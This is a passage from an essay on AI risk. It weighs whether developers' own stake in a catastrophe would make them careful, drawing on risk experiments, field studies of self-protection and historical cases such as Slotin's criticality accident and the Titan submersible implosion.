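
Each group had ten players, who could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150, while others knew only that it could be any number in a given range, with equal probability. The players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, then made their actual purchases in a single round.

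The cheap chips alone could bring the group to only 100, so reaching a higher threshold depended on the expensive ones. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip cuts the risk of disaster by about 1 percentage point. The chip is then worth about €0.20 to its buyer, which is 1 per cent of €15, or €0.15, plus the €0.05 payment. The table shows the value of a chip, calculated in this way, for each range, assuming the group has already bought enough chips to be within that range. For a known threshold, it shows the value of the chip that brings the group's total to 150.

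| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip is worth its €1 price to the buyer only in the top two rows, the only rows where any group succeeded. The chip is worth ten times as much to all ten players together, so for the group it is a good purchase in every row. Uncertainty about the threshold created an incentive gap. Players who kept their euros were following their private interest, so thinking more clearly would not have made them pay.

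Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found earlier that groups cooperated well if they knew the threshold but not how much they would lose by missing it. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the chip that brings the total to 150 still prevents the whole loss, which is €15 on average. Players therefore have as much reason to buy it as if they knew the loss would be €15.

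The person in AI Impacts' example sees a 1 per cent chance that a record-sized model has reached the dangerous scale. That person is in much the same position as the players in the bottom row, because most of the benefit of stopping would go to other people.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested the same problem over ten rounds in the game with six players and $40 each. For ten groups, the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, and a computer picked it only at the end. Three of these groups paid in at least $120, compared with nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120.

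But the players who didn't know the threshold were far more careful than their private interest required. Their groups paid $101 on average. The researchers calculated that players who cared only about their own money would have paid about $11 between them, and that the best amount for the group as a whole was about $107.

Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A vague warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, made little difference. After a precise warning, that it lay between $108 and $132, payments rose sharply, and seven of ten groups reached $120. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise in payments. If AI developers behave similarly, an accident that showed roughly how close they were to losing control would encourage more restraint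 than one that showed only that they could lose it.

### Learning from a run of luck

In these games, players could read the odds on a screen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who had to discover them. In the study, 100 students in Israel made several choices between gambles. Half the students saw a written description. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, to see what it paid, before choosing for real money.

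In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons.

People who read about a rare outcome often give it more weight than its probability deserves, but students who learned about it by trying the gambles acted as if they gave it too little. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times for each gamble. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing a loss that happens one time in ten. Across all the problems, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest.

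Some researchers concluded that these students had weighed what they saw correctly but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are not the whole explanation. The dispute affects whether the students made a mistake, because stopping early was itself reasonable. More presses would have taken only time, but a loss of 32 points was worth only 64 cents. A developer who stopped testing equally soon would have much less excuse, because the possible loss is far larger.

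Knowing the odds doesn't always protect people either. In other experiments, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred the gamble.

Ines, the head of the AI company, could change her mind in the same way. Suppose she believes her safety team's memo, which says that each release carries a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone, and she releases ten models. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 82 per cent if the memo is right and 100 per cent if there is no danger, so a clean record should barely change her estimate. But ten successful launches may affect her more than a number she read two years ago. She also can't correct the error by waiting for a more typical sample, because anyone alive to look at the record will find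 no extinctions in it.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offered people a prize for finishing first, a reason to take risks that the climate games lacked. They analysed the choices of 338 people from an online recruitment platform, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

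A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The more often players had chosen unsafe development, the likelier this was, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, each player could expect:

| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

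At the two higher risks, the players would do much better if both stayed safe. But even at 90 per cent, a player whose rival always plays safe can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round. That round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The rival may then play unsafe too, and the two can end up near the bottom right of the table. So frequent unsafe play, which the researchers saw at every level of risk, needn't mean that people misunderstood the game.

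Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but people played no more safely at the higher risk. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict how they raced. In the Spanish experiment, raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent had made people more careful. The prize for coming first may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the Spanish players experienced both levels of risk, while each racer saw only one.

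The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. When the players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who were behind tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, but this pattern was less consistent. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they can't isolate the effect of one move on the next. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with these patterns predicted in advance.

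The game also differs from a race towards a shared catastrophe because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player who feared it could avoid it by letting the rival win. Developers who fear extinction can't escape it that way, so if they are sure their rivals will continue, they have less reason to hold back than these players had.

### How AI developers differ from the players

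The players risked a few tens of euros at most. People who could lose their lives should be more careful, and would probably test a gamble more than 15 times. But developers also have far more to win. Larger stakes make people more cautious only if the danger grows by more than the prize, and it may not for someone like Ines, who has $500 million to gain and a 1 per cent risk of death.

Vriens and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, during the first months of Covid-19. They expected people living through a physical danger to cooperate more, but the groups paid about as much as before and succeeded about as often. Participants risked only money, and the same amount as in 2018, so the result doesn't measure how careful people were about the disease itself.

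Most of the experiments relied heavily on students. That may matter less than it seems, because students in Bonn and people on an Australian campus did nearly as well as the visitors to the Barcelona fair. But researchers put players in these games whether or not the players thought the risk was worth taking, whereas AI developers chose to take their risk. This should make developers less careful than a random group of players.

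Developers can also talk to each other, which should make them more careful. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, ran a version of the climate game with 351 students in Kunming, at a 50 per cent risk. Some groups could exchange anonymous answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target. This raised the success rate from just over 50 per cent to over 90 per cent in groups of three, from above 30 to 60 per cent in groups of seven, and from about 10 to 20 per cent in groups of eleven. Two repeats, one with people from 33 countries, gave nearly the same results. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage, as long as new companies don't keep joining them.

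Talk worked less well when players didn't know the threshold at which the danger began. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in such games people tend to pledge less than they propose for the group, then pay less than they pledged. Regulation could do more than talk because a government can fine a company that breaks a pledge, and a large enough fine would make restraint in the company's financial interest even when the threshold is uncertain.

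The players also knew the odds of disaster, and in most of the games they saw after every round what everyone else had done. Developers, by contrast, disagree about the odds by factors of thousands, and one company can train a dangerous model without its rivals knowing. Both differences probably make developers less careful than the players, because they can more easily believe that holding back is unnecessary or that nobody else is doing it.

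## How people behave when their own lives or fortunes are at risk

Outside the laboratory, people can lose far more than a few tens of euros. A bad decision about whether to wear a seat belt, insure a house or visit a crowded shop during an epidemic can wipe out their savings or kill them. Researchers can't set the odds of these decisions, so it is harder to work out which choice would have served a person best. But they can watch thousands or even millions of people and see what changes when new evidence or a new law arrives.

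### Staying at home in 2020

Americans made far fewer visits to shops and restaurants in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 reached the United States and many state and local governments ordered them to stay at home. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) estimated how much of the fall came from these orders, using location records from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by about 60 per cent between the start of March and the middle of April.

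The orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. Visits were far lower when an order was in force, but the spread of the virus frightened customers and governments at the same time, so Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same local area that faced different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 per cent.

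Several details suggest that people were protecting themselves. Visits began falling before most of the orders, and fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers also shifted from the busiest shops to quieter ones in the same trade.

The comparison across borders may still understate the effect of government orders. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa, businesses in both states lost customers because of it, but the method counts the loss in Iowa as voluntary. Some of the "voluntary" fall also came from businesses that closed and employers who sent staff home, which left customers little choice. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state policies, though it couldn't rule out that the job losses had begun earlier. But even if the orders had three times the effect Goolsbee and Syverson estimate,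 they would explain only about a third of the fall in visits.

Some people stayed at home partly to protect others, so self-interest does not explain all of the fall. But those who were afraid for themselves could make themselves safer that same day by staying at home, whatever their neighbours did. Ines, the head of the AI company, cannot protect herself by holding back her own model if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one.

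### Doctors who stopped smoking

Cigarettes usually take decades to kill, whereas Covid could kill within weeks. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950, and doctors were among the first people to see it. The following year, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began a study of British doctors that lasted half a century. It found that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than people who had never smoked, and that those who stopped at 50 regained about six of those years. A doctor who stopped got nearly all of that benefit himself, whether or not anyone else stopped.

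Well over half of the male doctors smoked cigarettes when the study began, compared with fewer than one in five of those still taking part in 1990. This comparison overstates how many quit, because smokers were dying faster and so leaving the study. Surveys that question a new group of people each time avoid this problem. In American surveys between 1974 and 1991, smoking fell from about 19 to 3 per cent among doctors, from 32 to 18 per cent among registered nurses, and from 37 to 26 per cent among all adults.

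Knowing the danger can't be the whole reason smoking declined among doctors, since nurses knew it too and looked after the same dying patients. Doctors were richer and had spent longer in education, and in every occupation richer, more educated people gave up faster. Doctors who smoked also came to look foolish in front of patients and colleagues. And some of the decline came from young doctors who never started, which is much easier than stopping.

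Still, most doctors who smoked did eventually quit, even though they were addicted and the danger was slow. It took them decades. Quitting late still helps a smoker, but a developer who was equally slow to accept that her models were dangerous might not get the chance to stop.

### Avoiding a test for Huntington disease

People sometimes prefer not to know how much danger they are in. Huntington disease is an inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether a person carries it.

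Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study that followed 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. None had taken the genetic test when they joined, and fewer than 10 per cent took it during the study to find out whether they would fall ill. Others took it only to confirm what their symptoms had already made fairly clear.

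At each visit, a clinician examined the participants and estimated how likely they were to have the disease, but did not tell them the estimate. Some untested people had signs that made the disease at least 99 per cent certain. On average, these people put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52 per cent, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of carrying it.

Their plans were optimistic too. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they didn't. People who were unsure whether they had it retired at the same rate as people who were certain they were healthy, even when their symptoms put their risk at 90 per cent or more.

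Oster and colleagues don't think these people made a mistake. Like Tom in the chemical plant, they may have gained more from years of hope than they lost through bad planning. This would explain why people became more likely to take the test as their symptoms worsened, since planning for a healthy old age does more harm when a healthy old age is less likely.

The best alternative explanation is that the disease keeps patients from noticing their symptoms. In *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need in order to notice their own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who already knew they had the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the people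 with the clearest signs were the most likely to report no risk at all. If they were choosing to be hopeful, we would expect them to give up hope as the evidence became overwhelming.

This objection badly weakens the most striking figures, which come from people who were already ill, but it doesn't explain why people without the gene also avoid the test. A simpler reason is that there is no cure and they can't unlearn a bad result. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60 per cent of people with a family history took a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer and 40 per cent took one for colon cancer, while only 25 per cent were interested in one for Alzheimer's disease. Doctors can do much more for someone at risk of breast or colon cancer than of Alzheimer's, so people may be more willing to learn about a danger they can do something about.

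Ines can do something about her danger, because she could cancel the release after a bad test result. If she avoided testing out of dread, she would give up far more than the people in this study did.

### Turning down cheap flood insurance

Many homeowners do not insure themselves against floods, although they easily could. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, studied houses in high-risk flood zones in 20 American states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2017. Nearly all flood insurance there comes from a federal programme, which charged homeowners about two-thirds of what it could expect to pay them. At that price, anyone who disliked risk even slightly should have bought it, but fewer than 60 per cent of homeowners did.

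Wagner estimated how much homeowners valued insurance by using two reforms in which Congress raised prices for older houses but not newer ones. The share of homeowners with insurance fell by 2.7 percentage points for each $1 increase in the price of $1,000 of cover. From this she estimates that only about half of homeowners would pay a price equal to their own expected payout.

There are several ways in which turning down the insurance could have been sensible, and Wagner considers each in turn:

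- Homeowners might have counted on government aid. But the typical grant was about $4,500, and it would have had to be more than ten times as large to explain why so many went without insurance.
- They might have been unable to afford it. But premiums were only about 1 per cent of median household income, and more people bought insurance after a flood, so many could evidently find the money.
- Buying it might have been too much trouble. But people often bought a policy along with their house and let it lapse a year later, when renewing meant only posting a cheque or paying online.
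- They might have planned to walk away from a ruined house and leave the bank with the loss. But more than three-quarters of homeowners owned at least a fifth of the value of their home outright, and foreclosures rose only slightly after hurricanes.

Wagner thinks misjudging the risk is probably an important part of the answer. In one survey she cites, about 40 per cent of people in high-risk zones were not at all worried about a flood in the next ten years. They may have been learning from experience, like the students who pressed buttons to discover the odds. About 2 per cent of policies led to a claim in a given year. If every house faced that risk, two-thirds of owners would go 20 years without a flood.

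The insurance may also have been a worse deal than it looks. Without Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the average price was about equal to the average payout. Ignoring Katrina accounts for about 45 per cent of the gap between what insurance was worth and what people would pay for it. But insurance exists to cover disasters like Katrina, and even at a price equal to the average payout, nearly everyone who disliked risk should have bought it. Collier et al. say researchers still don't know exactly why people value insurance so little.

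Homeowners do seem to know which houses are in more danger. Owners of houses on raised foundations, which suffer less flood damage, were about 25 per cent less likely to buy insurance at the same price. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), in *Voluntary Purchases and Adverse Selection in the Market for Flood Insurance*, studied people who bought cover voluntarily. Fathom (2021), a flood-modelling company that took part in the study, reports that these buyers tended to live where its model showed dangers missing from the official maps. Fathom has an interest in its model being right, but the finding is compatible with Wagner's, because people can know that their street floods more than the next one and still underestimate how often it floods.

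### Seat belts before and after the law

Homeowners with federally backed mortgages in high-risk zones were supposed to buy flood insurance, but nobody enforced the rule and many homeowners had never heard of it. Governments made much more effort to enforce seat-belt laws. In Britain, despite years of advertising, about 40 per cent of drivers and front-seat passengers wore a belt before it became compulsory in 1983. Afterwards more than 90 per cent did. In American cities, belt use rose from about 14 per cent in 1984, when New York passed the first state law, to about 42 per cent three years later, when many other states had passed their own.

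A seat belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by about 45 per cent. Suppose a driver who doesn't wear one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year. At the American value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, wearing a belt is worth about $600 a year to him, or 60 cents on each of 1,000 trips. If he dislikes belts so much that he would pay more than that to avoid wearing one, leaving it off serves his private interest.

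Now the government introduces a $50 fine, and the police catch him once a year, which is more often than most drivers could expect. The fine adds 5 cents to the cost of each trip without a belt. If he had been weighing the costs carefully, he would change his mind only if avoiding the belt was worth between 60 and 65 cents a trip to him. Very few drivers can have been in that range, yet about half of all British drivers changed their behaviour. Most of them had probably never weighed the costs.

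That makes seat belts one of the clearest cases of tracking failure, although the fine is not the only reason a law changes behaviour. Many people dislike breaking the law whatever the penalty, and a law also lets passengers put on a belt without seeming to criticise the driver's skill. In New Hampshire, which has never required adults to wear belts, about seven in ten now do, so habits can change a good deal without a local law.

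### Private pilots and airline pilots

Fear of death does not seem to be enough to make flying safe. A pilot who crashes is likely to die whether she is flying her own small plane or an airliner, but the two kinds of flying have very different safety records. In the United States, private and other non-airline flying has about one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours in the air, while the airlines have had fewer than one for every 10 million since 2010. At those rates, someone who flies a small plane for 100 hours a year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident that year, while an airline pilot who flies 800 hours has less than a 1 in 12,000 chance.

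Training is an obvious difference. An American can get a private licence after 40 hours of flying, while an airline pilot normally needs 1,500. A private pilot then has to fly with an instructor once every two years, whereas airlines regularly put their crews through simulated emergencies. Airliners also carry two pilots, who check each other's work, and have better instruments and backup systems.

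An airline captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both agree that a flight is safe, and either can stop it. A private pilot decides alone, so if he badly wants to get home, he has to talk himself out of flying into a storm. Federal investigators look into both airline and private crashes. When they find a fault in an airline's procedures, the regulator can make every crew change them, but private pilots may never read the investigators' report.

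The two kinds of flying also differ in ways that have little to do with care. Airliners can climb above most bad weather and use airports with long runways and air traffic controllers. They also spend more of each flight cruising, which is safer than taking off or landing. Counting accidents per flight would therefore narrow the gap but still leave it very large. Some private pilots accept the risk because they love flying, and an airline's precautions would cost far more than most of them could afford. Business jets with professional crews have a safety record much closer to the airlines', which suggests that the crew and the aircraft account for a lot of the difference.

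Airlines have strong incentives to prevent crashes, which can kill hundreds of passengers and drive away thousands more. Those incentives may well explain why airlines pay for all this safety. But the pilot's fear of death, which is present in both cockpits, accounts for only a small part of that safety. An AI company would be unwise to assume that its staff will be careful enough just because their own lives are at risk.

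### What bankers knew before 2008

Bankers before the 2008 financial crisis were more like AI developers than motorists or homeowners are, because they made fortunes from a risky business that could also ruin them. Economists disagree about whether the bankers misjudged the danger or were paid so well that the risk was worth taking.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied nearly a hundred American banks. They found that chief executives didn't sell their shares before the crisis or protect themselves against a fall in price, and so lost about $30 million on average. Banks did no better if their chief executive's interests were closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Large cash bonuses and share options, which critics blamed for encouraging recklessness, weren't associated with worse results.

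This is the closest these studies come to testing whether a driver is more careful when his children are in the back seat. Chief executives with a lot to lose were no more careful than those with less at stake. They also did not sell their shares, as they should have if they had known a crash was imminent. Both facts suggest that they held false beliefs about the risk.

But a chief executive who shares his shareholders' interests doesn't necessarily share everyone else's. Like the owners of Ines's company, a bank's shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so they may want the bank to take risks that are bad for the country. A chief executive who serves them well will take those risks. The banks whose chief executives were better aligned with shareholders could have done poorly because of an incentive gap, or because a gamble that had looked good turned out badly.

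*The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers received from 2000 until the two investment banks collapsed in 2008. The executives had taken out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, from bonuses and from selling shares. Bebchuk and colleagues wrote in the Financial Times that they were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by, their leadership", although the press had assumed that the collapse wiped out their wealth.

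The two studies can both be right about the same person. Suppose a banker starts with $50 million in shares. Over eight years of reckless lending, he takes out $100 million. Then the bank collapses, and his remaining shares, worth $80 million at their peak, become worthless. He loses $80 million in the crisis but ends up $50 million richer than when he started.

Whether recklessness paid also depends on what he would have earned by being careful. Suppose a cautious bank would have paid him $30 million and left him with his original $50 million in shares. He would have had $80 million instead of $100 million, so recklessness made him richer even though it destroyed the bank. If he had known exactly when the crash would come, he could have sold the last of his shares and finished with $180 million. He kept them, which suggests that he didn't know the date, though he may still have known that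 the bank was taking dangerous risks.

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* quotes both sides on whether executives' incentives contributed to the credit crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz write that "Bank CEO incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Bebchuk and colleagues say only that the influence of incentives "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously", which is reasonable because a study of two failed banks can't show that pay caused the banks' risk-taking.

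In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied how bankers spent their own money to find out what they believed about the housing market. They compared the home purchases of about 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into investments, with those of lawyers and stock analysts who had no special knowledge of housing. The managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger. Anyone who saw the crash coming should have sold their home or put off buying. The managers' homes were significantly worse investments than those of the comparison groups.

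These managers earned no bonus for overpaying for their own houses, so their purchases are better evidence of false belief than anything in the studies of executive pay. In an early version of their study, Cheng and colleagues also found that lawyers who specialised in property did better with their homes than the managers did. Perhaps people who knew the housing market well could see some of the danger.

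Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the study's premise "somewhat flimsy". It notes that the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that bet against mortgage investments, had a mansion. People buy houses to live in, and someone with a large bonus may want a bigger one even if its price is likely to fall. Comparing the managers with other well-paid people only partly answers this objection, because the managers' incomes may have been rising faster.

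The managers may also have believed in the housing boom because their careers depended on it. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests that the bubble's hype may have blinded them to warning signs. In that case, both their incentives and their false beliefs contributed to their behavior. The evidence for false belief is strongest for the mid-level managers, who didn't run the banks. The people at the top had already taken money out, which made being wrong much less costly for them.

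AI executives can also take out money before their companies fail. That money can't protect them from extinction, though they can enjoy it until then. The bankers' pay is therefore a better guide to how developers will treat risks to their companies than to how they will treat risks to their lives.

### When people protect themselves

In these cases, people protected themselves most readily when they could see the danger and reduce it by their own efforts. Shoppers could follow the local death count and stay at home, and doctors could stop smoking. Homeowners could protect themselves just as effectively, but in most years they could not see the danger, and many did nothing. The cases are not a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often people neglect their own safety.

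An AI catastrophe would be harder to guard against on both counts, especially for a developer with a determined rival. Seat belts and airlines are more hopeful examples, because safety improved a great deal in both cases even though people did not value their lives more than before.

| Case | Personal stake | How visible and immediate the danger was | Whether people acted | What changed their behaviour |
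|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers in 2020 | Illness or death | Very visible; days or weeks away | Yes, most cut their visits sharply | Fear and local deaths; legal orders added a little |
| Doctors who smoked | About ten years of life | Well documented, but decades away | Yes, but slowly | Medical evidence, and probably the opinion of colleagues |
| People at risk of Huntington disease | Plans for the rest of their lives; no cure | Hidden at first; years away | Few took the test | Worsening symptoms |
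| Homeowners in flood zones | Much of the value of a house | Out of sight in most years | Over 40 per cent had no insurance | Recent floods and lower prices |
| Drivers without seat belts | Injury or death | Familiar, but tiny on each trip | Most did not until the law changed | Enforced laws, then habit |
| Pilots | Death | Well known and immediate | Both kinds took care, but airlines were far safer | Training, equipment, a second opinion and binding rules |
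| Bankers before 2008 | Shares, jobs and the value of their homes | Disputed, and hidden by rising prices | Mostly not | Little before the crash itself |

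## Historical cases used as analogies

Arguments about AI often rely on a few famous stories, whereas field studies cover thousands or even millions of people. Some of the stories are about inventors killed by their own inventions, and others about scientists who saw a danger and stopped. Each story is relevant to AI only to the extent that we know what the people believed, what they stood to lose and what they would have had to give up to be cautious.

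### Inventors who harmed themselves

The rocket builder Max Valier was killed in Berlin in May 1930 when an engine he was testing exploded and a piece of metal cut an artery in his chest. His assistants survived. Valier mostly risked his own life, so an incentive gap can't explain much of what he did. He could also learn from each smaller explosion before the fatal one, and his colleagues could learn from the one that killed him.

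Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. By early 1923 he had to take time off to recover from lead poisoning. In 1924, after five workers at a New Jersey plant had died from making the additive, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters, sniffed it for about a minute and said he could do so every day without harm.

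The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* counts Midgley among the people who deluded themselves. But he had already been ill from lead, so he can't have thought it was harmless. He may have thought that only heavy exposure was dangerous, which would have been convenient because his career depended on leaded petrol. He died in 1944 of strangulation, not lead poisoning, when he was caught in the ropes of a device he had built to lift himself out of bed after he caught polio.

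Most of the harm from leaded petrol fell on the millions of people who breathed the exhaust for decades. This makes it a good analogy for diffuse harm from AI, which a company could cause for profit without deceiving itself. It is a weaker analogy for a catastrophe that would also harm AI developers, because Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, could expect to escape most of the damage.

The companion's case against Ronald Fisher is weaker. Fisher was a great statistician and a smoker who disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39 per cent more often than non-smokers. Smoking therefore accounts for 39 of every 139 cases among long-term smokers, so the chance that it caused Fisher's is about 28 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know whether it did.

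### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Louis Slotin understood the danger he was in. He was a physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He and his colleagues brought pieces of plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand to find out how much a bomb needed.

In August 1945 his colleague Harry Daghlian broke the rules by doing one of these experiments at night with only a guard in the room. He dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core and set off a burst of radiation, and Daghlian died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules but let people keep working by hand.

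Nine months later, Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a metal shell over it, using a screwdriver instead of spacers to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived.

Slotin believed the danger was real because he had seen what happened to Daghlian. He could have removed most of it in a few minutes with a pair of spacers. The war was over, so he had no enemy to beat. Unless he valued looking fearless more than his life, this was a tracking failure. Practice probably made it worse, since a rare danger can feel smaller after a run of safe demonstrations, as happened with the students who learned the odds by pressing buttons.

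After Slotin's death, the laboratory stopped these experiments until its staff could do them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. AI developers could not change their methods after an accident that killed everyone.

### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush knew less about his danger than Slotin did, partly because he got rid of people who tried to warn him. His company, OceanGate, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 it imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush, who was piloting it, and four other people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes warnings that began more than five years before the implosion.

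In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave Rush a list of 26 components that needed attention and asked for more tests of the hull. A transcript released by the U.S. Coast Guard records their argument. When asked whether flaws in offcuts from the hull concerned him, Rush answered "Not at all" and said it was like judging a car factory by what was in its dumpster. According to LBC's *OceanGate boss claimed 'No-one is dying under my watch'* (2024), he also said "I have no desire to die" and called the venture one of the safest things he would ever do. He fired Lochridge four days later. More than 20 submersible experts then signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's normal practices, and he saw a draft of it.

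In April 2019 Karl Stanley, who ran his own submersible, went down in the Titan with Rush, heard noises like gunshots coming from one part of the hull, and told Rush he suspected a flaw. In an email released by the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush replied that he would "even shut down the company" before operating an unsafe submersible. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic, and the company soon found a large crack in the hull. Rush cancelled the trip and also fired the director. He eventually scrapped the hull, but only after at least one more dive with people aboard.

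OceanGate built a second hull, which made a loud bang as it surfaced from a dive in July 2022. Its sensors showed that it behaved differently afterwards. Rush had often said that noise from the hull after a quiet period would give ample warning of danger. The hull had been quiet in 2021 and was noisy in 2022, so by his own rule he should have stopped. The company had the sensor readings but plotted them against time instead of depth, which hid the change. To save money, the company left the Titan outdoors for much of the Canadian winter, then took it back to the Titanic in 2023.

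Rush gave up a damaged hull in 2019, but in 2023 he dived in another damaged one. By then the senior people who had persuaded him to stop the first time were gone, and the Coast Guard thinks nobody who remained had the standing to challenge him. This is good evidence of tracking failure, because his life was at stake both times but the advice he was getting had become much worse.

Money may also have played a part. In 2023 OceanGate was asking staff to go without pay for a while, and Rush was lending it large sums, so stopping would have cost him more than it would have in 2019. But someone who is willing to take a risk for money still has reason to find out how big the risk is, and redrawing a graph takes almost no effort. He would fail to redraw it only if he hadn't thought of it or was afraid of what it would show.

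The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* blames groupthink and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. It also shows how uncertain the danger was. If the whole hull was as strong as the strongest sample the investigators tested, it should have survived its last dive. If it was as weak as the weakest sample, it might have used up more than 82 per cent of its working life before that dive began. Rush could have known that he had no way to predict how many dives the hull would survive.

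Stanley believes Rush did know. According to The Maritime Executive, he testified that Rush expected it to end this way and wanted to be the most famous of his famous relatives. Rush clearly wanted to make history, and he may have accepted a large risk to do it. But if he had been content to die for fame, he would have had little reason to scrap the first hull. Stanley was also speaking after the disaster, when Rush's recklessness was much easier to see.

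Fortune (2024) reports that Rush's lead engineer, Tony Nissen, refused to pilot the Titan because he didn't trust the operations staff. He could protect himself by staying out of the submersible. An engineer at an AI company who distrusts her colleagues can resign, but resigning wouldn't protect her from a system that might kill everyone.

### Could a bomb burn the sky?

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb would kill everyone. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe did the calculations and soon concluded that this couldn't happen, because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

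Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first bombs. Even on assumptions that made ignition as easy as possible, they found that the energy lost would be at least 1.6 times the energy gained. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

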